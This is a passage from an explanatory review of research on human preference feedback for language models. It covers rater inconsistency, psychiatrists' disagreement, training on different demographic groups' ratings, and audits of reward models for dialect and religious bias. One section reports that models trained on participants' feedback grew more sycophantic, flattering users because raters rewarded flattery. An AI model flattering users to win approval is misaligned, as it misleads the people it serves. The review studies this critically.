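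Asking a careless rater again can recover their preference, but this doesn't help with raters who have none. Suppose 75% of raters with a view prefer the sympathetic reply to the panicking user, but a third of the pool has no view and picks at random. The sympathetic reply then wins 67% of comparisons, and its fitted lead falls from 1.10 to 0.69. Hiring more raters from the same source would not restore the original lead.

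The developer could also ask everyone the same questions twice to find out whether the half-and-half pool contains two groups or only people who waver, which agreement between raters does not reveal. Members of the two groups would agree with themselves 63% of the time on average, while people who waver would do so only 50.5% of the time, the same rate at which two raters drawn at random agree with each other.

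Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have put great effort into combining preferences but very little into checking that the answers they collect express preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random over time. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference while answering, so describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different choices.

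One paper places ratings on a spectrum from no signal to strong signal and applies it to PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and the scores they gave the replies. It reports 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Example | Cases | Proposed treatment |
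|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
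| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection got 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The proportions are not estimates for rating in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. They also relied on judgement to sort the cases, classifying one as a non-attitude largely when they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk ended up in that category.

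The paper is also unclear about how common inconsistency is in PRISM. At the same similarity threshold, the main text reports conflicting scores for 19.9% of similar pairs, while an appendix reports 54.9%.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four checks that a developer could build into its own rating tasks:

- Repeat an item later, to see whether the answer is stable.
- Reword an item without changing its meaning.
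- Swap the order of the responses.
- Compare a rater's answers to different items that concern the same value.

Widely used preference datasets rarely contain the repeated items needed for the first check. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating job adds only $250.

None of these checks would show that one rater consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both raters would look stable, and their different readings of the instructions would look like a disagreement about values. To tell the two apart, the developer has to interview raters or test whether particular items work differently for different groups.

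In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. To test the effect of rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in the dataset that they considered equivalent. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

The average matters as well, because a change in wording can move many individual ratings and leave the average almost unchanged. When the prompts concerned finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters moved by more than 30 points, but they moved in both directions and the averages were 48 and 49. When the prompts concerned overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% moved that far and the average fell from 80 to 65. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably think that one of the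 reactor prompts sounds more reckless.

### What the consistency filter removed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out the more inconsistent raters in PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. A developer should probably adopt the filter if it removes noise, but if it removes people with a different view of harm, the developer would be changing its policy while describing the change as quality control.

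For the filter, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same person's scores, and counted a low ratio as consistent. The filter does not use repeated answers.

This ratio can mislead because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. One rater might give every self-harm prompt about 90 and every privacy prompt about 10, while another gives mild prompts 20 and severe ones 90, whatever the theme. The first rater would have a very low ratio and the second a ratio near 1, so the first would do better under the filter. Yet the second may be paying closer attention and might repeat every score exactly if asked again.

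The raters who passed the filter were also stricter. Those in the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than those in the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases ratings towards permissiveness. The results would fit equally well if the measure classified people who see degrees of harm as inconsistent. Dropping the less consistent of two equal halves would raise the whole pool's average by about 6.6 points, half the gap between them.

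The 18.6% figure for changed verdicts is harder to assess because the paper does not explain how it follows from the reported counts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. This verdict differed from the full pool's on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half.

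It also lacks a comparison with raters removed at random, which matters because small panels can reach different verdicts by chance. If 55% of a pool considers a prompt harmful, two panels of five drawn from that pool will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. Repeating the draw many times reduces this problem, but removing half the pool could still change a close verdict, regardless of which raters leave.

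The filter therefore left a stricter pool of raters. It may also have removed some noise, but this test cannot show how much. A demographic table would not reveal the change, since age, sex, race, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. A better test would repeat items, remove the people whose answers changed, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of people at random.

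### When the raters are psychiatrists

Developers often respond to unreliable ratings by hiring experts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. Each psychiatrist scored the same 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction, rating eight qualities from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). They used a detailed rubric, after a 90-minute session to align how they applied it.

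The table shows agreement as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters or error. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 counts as poor agreement.

| Quality | Agreement | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
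| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores would raise the best of these figures only to 0.556. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least on those about ADHD, though the gap was only about 0.14 points.

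In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was lenient if it could not. Rater B worried that a safe but cold response would make a person close the chat and not try again. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which are usually unavailable to a chatbot.

Such differences affected the boundaries scores. C gave 92% of responses a 2, because C expected a chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where A gave a 4, C gave a 2. The average of those two scores is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer with slightly overbearing advice, a description neither psychiatrist had chosen.

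Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better measurement could not resolve it. That seems too strong for the boundaries score. The rubric requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, and the two psychiatrists apparently had different ideas of what counts as one. A developer could ask separately whether the response includes a statement that it comes from an AI, which anyone can check, and whether it should include one. The psychiatrists might still disagree about the second question, but they would both be answering the same question.

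C's harm scores also complicate the account of a consistent clinical philosophy. C saw the least danger in the responses, since a 5 on Jafari and colleagues' rubric means no foreseeable harm, but they interpret the scores as showing that C saw the most.

Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study cannot show whether they would have given the same scores a month later. Their explanations make it unlikely that the scores were pure noise, but people can also come up with reasons for a score after giving it. The study also had no lay raters, and nothing in it suggests that they would have done better.

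The study undermines the idea that hiring experts removes the developer's choice. If 3 were the pass mark for boundaries, psychiatrist A's scores would pass every response and psychiatrist C's would fail at least 92% of them. By choosing a psychiatrist, the developer would also be choosing a standard, perhaps without noticing. Expertise is still valuable for questions such as whether advice contradicts clinical evidence, although the three psychiatrists agreed poorly even on correctness. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, reporting agreement for each quality, and sending the most disputed cases for human review instead of averaging the scores.

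### From different judgements to different models

Some of these differences would probably disappear in preference-based adjustment. A psychiatrist who gives every response one point less than a colleague still ranks any two responses in the same order, so a developer who collects comparisons would see no disagreement. Four chatbots answered each message in Jafari and colleagues' study, so the scores could be converted into comparisons to see how much disagreement remains. Similarly, a group in POPQUORN that rates every email 0.2 points politer than another group does may still agree with that group about which of two emails is politer.

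Other differences could grow, since training with a weak penalty amplifies slight majorities. Raters with no view would weaken the training signal if they chose at random, but they could train the model to give longer responses if they tended to pick the longer one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

To find out which of these effects would dominate, researchers have to do more than study ratings. They have to train copies of the same model on judgements from different people, keep everything else the same, and compare how the copies behave.

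## Training experiments that change who rates

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained copies of seven small language models on ratings from different social groups and compared what the copies wrote. They also varied how they used the ratings, so the study gives an idea of how much the choice of raters matters compared with decisions that developers usually treat as technical.

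### Seven models and three pairs of groups

The researchers took prompts with gender-related keywords from existing test collections and had a chatbot without safety filtering answer them. They sometimes added an instruction, such as to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. They then selected 1,761 prompt-response pairs.

They then recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five items and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the response was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This gave 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. Each item had an average of 3.1 raters, and they did not agree on a score in 85.3% of cases.

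Some of this disagreement was associated with raters' gender, politics and race. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', and Black raters' were 44% higher than White raters'. The differences in probability are smaller than these differences in odds. For example, if 30% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 26% of men would.

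Ali and colleagues trained seven models with DPO, taking an equal number of ratings from each of the two groups they were comparing. The models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, and all were versions with few or no built-in refusals. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each of the trained models' answers a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes or no for emotional awareness. The table shows the differences, pooled over the seven models.

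| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

GPT-4o-mini judged about five more answers in every hundred to be emotionally aware when the feedback came from liberals. The groups' feedback on one quality did not significantly affect the other.

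### Interpreting the group effects

Conservatives and Black raters gave the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower on it. Scoring every response more leniently can't explain this, because it doesn't change how the responses rank. Either the groups ranked the responses differently, or one group's ratings gave a noisier training signal.

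The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard, because it applied one definition of emotional awareness to every model. If Black and White raters mean somewhat different things by the term, a model trained on Black raters' feedback could be better by their standard and still get a lower score. Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores of the White-trained and liberal-trained models as "improvements", which assumes that GPT-4o-mini's definition is right, when the experiment was supposed to examine disagreement over such standards. To settle it, they would have had to show both models' answers to members of both groups.

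They checked the judge against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. Random mistakes at that rate would make a real difference look smaller. If GPT-4o-mini gave the wrong yes or no 15% of the time in both directions, a measured gap of 0.049 would correspond to a true gap of 0.07. Systematic mistakes are more worrying, since a judge biased towards a certain style of sympathy could produce a gap this size by itself, and 50 responses are too few to rule that out.

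The p-values also account only for variation within and between the seven models, not for which people happened to sign up. Only 138 participants were Black, so the models in that comparison learned from at most 690 ratings per group. Another 138 Black raters might have produced a different gap. A useful control would be to train two models on different random samples of White raters and measure how much they differ. That difference may not be close to zero, because Orlikowski and colleagues found that individuals differ much more than demographic groups do.

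Every prompt concerned gender, the subject on which men and women might be expected to differ most. The sample came from two rich Western countries and included few conservatives or older people. The study gives reasonable evidence that changing the raters can change a small model's behaviour by a few percentage points, but weaker evidence about which group's feedback makes a model better.

### Keeping, averaging or discarding disagreement

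Ali and colleagues next pooled all the raters and varied how they handled disagreement about toxicity. The table compares each trained model with its untrained version. The label counts in the middle column follow from the dataset's size and the overall rate of disagreement.

| Treatment of the ratings | Labels left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
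| Average each item's ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only items with full agreement | About 260 | −0.039 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the −0.035 for gender, which is a gap between two trained models. The equivalent gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority is 0.084, more than twice as large. The choice of how to combine ratings therefore mattered more here than the ratio of men to women among the raters.

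Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information about safety, and that majority voting and consensus filtering weaken training by suppressing minority perspectives. But they did not give each method the same amount of data. Requiring full consensus left about a twentieth as many labels as keeping everything, and they acknowledge that it "results in fewer examples". DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, so the loss of usable comparisons may have been even larger, but they don't report how many each method produced. A model trained on so little data would probably have changed less, however the researchers had chosen the data.

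The experiment happens to test one explanation for the majority-vote result. Taking one rater's rating for each item cuts the data to 1,761 labels, as majority voting does, but it keeps minority opinions about as often as they occur. If suppressing those opinions caused the damage, this method should have beaten the majority vote, but it did slightly worse.

With about three raters per item and a five-point scale, a majority vote is often close to random. Suppose three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5 for toxicity. No rating has a majority, so the method picks one of the three at random. The average, rounded to 3, uses all three ratings. That would explain why averaging, with a third as many labels, did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it erases the disagreement completely.

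The results therefore support a more modest recommendation not to discard ratings. They do not show that a developer must preserve disagreement to make a model less toxic. Developers may have other reasons to preserve it, such as finding out later whose views were overruled, but a toxicity score can't measure those benefits.

### Rating scales and training methods

The comparison of rating scales has a similar problem. Every participant used a five-point scale, and Ali and colleagues made the three-point and two-point scales afterwards by merging categories. For the two-point version, they also dropped neutral ratings. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, the three-point scale by 0.225 and the two-point scale by 0.198. They describe the five-point scale as 22% more effective than the two-point one.

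Merging rating points creates ties, and ties give DPO no training signal. If ratings were spread evenly over five points, 80% of randomly chosen pairs would contain two different ratings, and merging to three points would reduce this to 64%. Dropping the neutral ratings and merging the rest to two points would leave 32% of the original pairs usable. Real ratings are not spread evenly, but on this calculation the coarsest scale achieved 82% of the effect with less than half of the comparisons. The experiment shows what is lost by discarding detail that a developer already has. Results might differ if raters saw only two buttons, since they might think less about each answer and rate more of them.

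The engineers' choice of training method had a larger effect than the rating scale or the raters' gender. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the average. On combined ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. The experiment used one implementation of each method and a small dataset, so it is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

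The same tests complicate Coyne's proposal to collect separate judgements on separate qualities. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, not significantly less than the 0.083 from training on emotional-awareness ratings. Training on emotional-awareness ratings also cut toxicity by about 0.146. The models seem to have learned, in part, to be nicer in general. If a company left toxicity to one panel and emotional tone to another, each panel might influence both.

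### Choosing among finished models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) drew on a larger and more varied group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, rated up to four chatbots' first replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with their favourite.

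When people write their own prompts, the choice of whom to recruit affects the questions as well as the ratings. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Ali and colleagues avoided this complication by giving everyone the same items.

Kirk and colleagues tested how rankings depend on the people sampled by repeatedly drawing groups of 100 participants and ranking the chatbots by how often each beat the others. The results varied enough between draws that the top ten models came out fairly even. Rankings also varied with participants' location and the topic of conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, and the open model Mistral 7B rose seven among participants in Africa. The open model Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial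 subjects but not in those where participants could discuss anything.

The researchers then imagined a small panel choosing one chatbot for everybody. Each panel had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, drawn from a sample matched to the US census, and picked the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers calculated how well that choice would suit the whole sample and particular groups within it. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Panels of 100 men also served the whole sample worse than mixed panels of 100.

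Panels of 100 White people seemed to choose better for the sample as a whole than representative panels did, but worse for people who were not White. Perhaps White participants, who formed the majority, agreed more closely on a favourite and so found it more reliably. Judging the panels by average satisfaction alone would have favoured the all-White panels and overlooked the worse result for people who were not White. Even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time when it was an option, so any single choice would have disappointed many people.

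The resampling changed who rated the 21 chatbots but didn't train any of them, so each panel could only choose among existing models. Training on preferences can produce a model that no company currently offers. If the penalty for departing from the original model is weak, training can also exaggerate a slight preference that a ranking would only record. The resampling results show that different people would pick different models, but not how far the same people's feedback would change one model.

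### Training on the PRISM participants' feedback

A follow-up, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did train models on these ratings. It started with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that had already been through the company's own preference training. One version was trained with DPO on everybody's feedback pooled together, and another also learned a short code for each person to adapt its replies to them. Two years after the original study, 530 participants from 52 countries came back to compare these versions without knowing which was which. They also tried the original Llama model and one that received a description of the user in its prompt.

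| Model | Favourite after first reply | Rating after conversation, against original model |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on pooled feedback | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Pooled feedback produced about three quarters of the improvement, and individual tailoring added about 1.5 points on the 0-to-100 rating scale. This is less than one might expect if individual differences are as large as Orlikowski and colleagues found. But each person had supplied only about 46 ratings on average, from about five conversations, which may be too few to learn someone's tastes.

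The training also had less encouraging effects. The trained versions gave longer first replies, and each additional 100 characters raised by 57% the odds that a participant would choose a reply. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply, while the individually adapted model kept more of its lead. An AI judge also scored the trained versions about half a point higher on a ten-point scale for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend rather than a tool. Participants tended to reward both traits, and their feedback taught the model to flatter even though the PRISM pool was unusually diverse.

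Everyone who judged the pooled model belonged to the pool that trained it, and the experiment lacked the most important comparison, a model trained on a different pool. Some of the improvement may have come from these particular people's preferences, and some from effects, such as longer replies, that almost any pool would have produced.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether AI could replace the human raters by having GPT-4o play each participant. Across all the trials, its rankings of the four models closely matched the human ones. But when it judged the participants' own transcripts, it put the two trained models in the wrong order and picked each participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time. Ali and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a different task, but Kirk and colleagues' results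 suggest that an AI judge is more trustworthy on a large gap, such as the one between trained and untrained models, than on a gap of 0.05 between two groups.

### Larger models

No public experiment appears to have repeated the comparison between groups on a deployed frontier model. The largest model that Ali and colleagues trained has 14 billion parameters, and Kirk and colleagues trained one with 8 billion. The effects could be smaller in a commercial product, because models without safety training start out more toxic and so have more room to improve, and because a company's other reward signals may outweigh one group's ratings. The effects could also be larger, because companies collect far more feedback and may optimise harder against it.

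The size of a score change gives little guidance on its own. In Ali and colleagues' study, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on 1,000 general-knowledge questions rose by 4.5 points after training on White raters' views of emotional awareness and fell by 5.5 points after training on the toxicity ratings that everyone agreed on. Neither kind of feedback concerned general knowledge. The scores of most of the smaller models changed less.

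A developer that knows who gave each judgement could run the missing experiment by training two copies of a current model, each on the same number of comparisons from a different pool of raters, and then showing the results to members of both pools. Outsiders don't have the data or the model to do this, so they have to look for the raters' influence in whatever the developer releases. Sometimes that includes a preference dataset or a reward model, but often it includes neither.

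## Audits of reward models and preference datasets

A released reward model scores any text, including text no rater saw. An auditor can therefore choose a prompt, write several answers that differ in a known way, and compare their scores without meeting the raters. If the developer has released a preference dataset, the auditor can also look for features the preferred responses share.

### Opinion polls as test questions

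Polls are a convenient source of prompts because pollsters have already recorded how different groups answer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, took 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships, and had reward models score every possible answer. A softmax function then turned the scores into shares that add up to one:

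share of answer c = exp(r(q, c)) / Σ exp(r(q, c′))

Here r(q, c) is the score of answer c to question q, and the sum runs over all the answers on offer. Elle compared these shares with the real answers of each demographic group:

alignment = average over all questions of (1 − D/D*)

D is the distance between the two sets of shares and D* is the largest possible distance, so an alignment of 1 is a perfect match. Elle used the Wasserstein distance for answers on a scale. It measures how far the shares would have to move along the scale to make the two sets equal, so a shift from "very good" to "very bad" counts for more than a shift to "somewhat good". For answers with no natural order, including those in PRISM, Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far each set of shares lies from the average of the two.

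The study covered seven open reward models: Beaver, DeBERTa, LLM-Blender, Starling, Ultra and two called Pythia. Their alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger Pythia, and alignment varied more between reward models than between groups. But the ranking of groups by alignment was broadly similar across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. Alignment was highest with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and lower with some religious groups and people with more extreme politics.

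The alignment figures are hard to interpret because they depend on how widely a reward model spreads its scores. A model with no preference among the answers can get a higher figure than one that favours the group's most popular answer. Suppose a group's answers to a four-point question split 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%. A reward model that gives all four answers the same score has an alignment of 0.87 with this group, while one that scores the most popular answer five points above the others has an alignment of 0.78.

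Ranking the groups avoids part of this problem, since every group is compared with the same reward model. But a reward model that gives all answers nearly equal scores will most closely match the groups whose opinions are most divided, and this alone could make seven models produce similar rankings. It could also explain the poor match with people of extreme political views, if they answer more uniformly than others. An auditor could test for this effect by ranking the groups against a hypothetical reward model that scores every answer the same. The rankings are also weak evidence that Southerners supplied the training labels, since raters can prefer a balanced reply to one that states their own opinion.

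Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding to the prompt a description of a demographic group, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group's answer filled in. Developers can't count on this steering to correct a reward model, because its effects on alignment were small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064 respectively) and its effects on stereotypes were unpredictable. Most reward models matched the groups better without any steering. With steering, LLM-Blender became significantly more likely to favour stereotyped sentences in 92% of the tests, while DeBERTa became less likely to in 72%.

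### The same text in two dialects

An auditor can test a reward model without polls by comparing its scores for two versions of the same text. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Rejected Dialects* to look for bias against African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They started with RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. They then translated its prompts and responses from White Mainstream English into African American Language, using 20 grammar and spelling rules that earlier researchers had checked with speakers of the dialect.

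The accuracy of 17 reward models fell by an average of four points when text was translated from mainstream English into African American English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, when a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply that supplied a PIN, but it reversed that preference when the question used African American grammar.

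Mire and colleagues also scored the two versions of each response directly. All 17 reward models favoured the mainstream version, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. The result did not hold for tweets and transcribed speech that were originally in African American Language and that people had translated into mainstream English. On those texts, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference.

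Mire and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the human texts, which had no prompts and did not resemble chatbot replies. The translation rules may have contributed as much. One translated reply invites the user to "uploat" blood test results, and a reward model that penalises misspellings would give this a lower score regardless of what it had learned about dialect. Adding the same number of misspellings, unrelated to any dialect, to the untranslated replies would show how much of the effect comes from spelling. Without that control, the audit shows that these reward models penalise the output of the translation rules, but it is weaker evidence that they penalise the dialect as people write it.

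The reward models also scored mainstream replies above dialect replies when the prompt was in the dialect. Whether that is a fault depends on what speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because nobody should get a less safe answer for asking in dialect.

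### Agreement with people's own choices

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) checks reward model scores against comparisons that members of a group made themselves, which neither of these designs does. It splits each participant's ratings from PRISM into pairs. A group's agreement rate is the share of its members' pairs that a reward model ranks as the participant did. The disparity for a characteristic such as religion is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates.

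Across nine reward models, the gap between religious groups ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points, and the gap between genders ranged from 0.8 to 5.6. Li and colleagues conclude that religion, ethnicity and location matter most.

Comparing the religious gap with the gender gap is not quite fair, because the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow with the number of groups, and there are ten religious groups but only three genders. If every group had a true agreement rate of 65% and supplied 200 comparisons, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points among ten groups and about 6 among three. One of the nine reward models had a religious gap of 10.1 points that was not statistically significant. The gap was significant for the other eight, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but its size is weak evidence of how badly any religion fares. A low agreement rate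 can also mean that a group's members gave noisier ratings, which no reward model could predict well.

In a second test, Li and colleagues had a language model answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with the reward model. "Non-religious" answers scored higher than those for any religion, and "non-binary" answers scored lower than male or female ones. But the test measures the reward model's response to the language model's impression of a Muslim or a non-binary person, which may be a caricature. Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven global distribution of raters caused the disparities, but they did not test this.

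Their repair, called FaRM, retrains the reward model on pairs of these imitated answers that it had scored very differently. Training minimises

(1 − λ) × (average squared difference between the two scores) + λ × (squared distance from the original parameters)

A small λ brings the scores closer together, while a large one preserves the original reward model. The table shows results for two reward models, with RewardBench scores in the last four rows.

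| Measure | Gemma 2B, before | After | Llama 3.2 3B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between groups, in points | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Hard chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

Li and colleagues describe the drop in benchmark scores, about 8%, as slight. But the Llama model's error rate more than doubled in both chat and reasoning. They also tried several values of λ and reported the one that did best on the test data, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

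A smaller gap doesn't prove that the repair worked either, because a reward model that gave random scores would agree with every group about half the time and have almost no gap. Li and colleagues say that agreement improved for groups the model had matched poorly and fell somewhat for others. A developer would want to see those changes for each group. A developer who makes scores equal is also setting a policy that two groups' answers deserve the same reward whatever they contain.

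### Patterns in the labels

An auditor who has the preference dataset can examine what raters chose as well as what a reward model learned from those choices. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examines the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, along with two versions of an open reward model from OpenAssistant, one trained without this dataset and one with it.

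They had GPT-4 Turbo mark every response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was supposed to teach, and the other 17 were possible side effects, such as eloquence or a positive tone. A regression then estimated how much each feature adds to the score when the others stay the same:

score = a constant for the prompt + Σ β(feature) × (1 if the response has the feature, 0 if not) + error

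Training on the dataset changed the coefficient (β) for harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this raised a harmless response's chance of beating an otherwise identical harmful one from 30% to 89%. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the training weakened the preference for eloquence, a side effect, but did not remove it.

Even so, the trained reward model gave the higher score to the response that the rater had rejected in 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. Their abstract ties the figure to pairs on which a language model disagreed with the raters, but their results give it for the whole dataset:

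| Effect of training on the pair | Share of all pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the rater before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Matched only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so the agreement rates must describe only the remainder.

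"Resistance" is a loaded name for what may be ordinary disagreement among people. If 74% of raters preferred the same response in every pair, a reward model that always chose the majority's favourite would still contradict 26% of individual labels. Revel and colleagues found that many pairs are nearly indistinguishable and that noisy labels explain part of the result. The last row of the table is more interesting because two separately trained AI models tended to agree with each other against the rater. The rater may have made a mistake, or both models may have learned the same idea of harmlessness from similar text. Revel and colleagues could not tell which without access to the pre-training text.

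In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derive the list of features from the preference data, so they can find features that an auditor writing the list in advance might leave out. They convert each response into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one response's numbers from the other's, and train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to a given pair. One language model describes each feature in words, and another checks the description against new examples. A regression then estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

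On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets in training, but these two would push a model in opposite directions on refusals. Some of LMArena's penalty is presumably deserved, since a response that refuses a harmless question should lose. But Movva and colleagues found that votes against refusals often favoured toxic content. When they relabelled the harmful examples, a reward model's safety score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose by 37%, with no loss in general performance.

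That gain is larger than most fixes in this field produce, and it came from overruling users' votes. A developer that relabels votes should record the change, or later auditors will attribute the company's view to the voters.

The method is also useful before anyone rates the responses, because raters can express a preference only about features that differ between the responses they see. If every response takes the same position on the environment, even a varied panel's ratings can't show that its members disagree about it. PRISM's responses, which came from 21 chatbots, differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. In the Community Alignment dataset, where one model wrote four deliberately diverse answers, the responses differed more in content, such as whether they stressed sustainability.

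The 32 features captured 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, leaving a third of that improvement unexplained. The features are also only correlated with raters' choices, so an auditor should read the underlying examples before concluding that a feature caused any of them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, which summarises a dataset as a short list of written principles from which a language model can reconstruct the raters' choices. The list is easier to read, but a principle that reproduces a choice may not be the reason the rater made it.

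### From a skewed score to its cause

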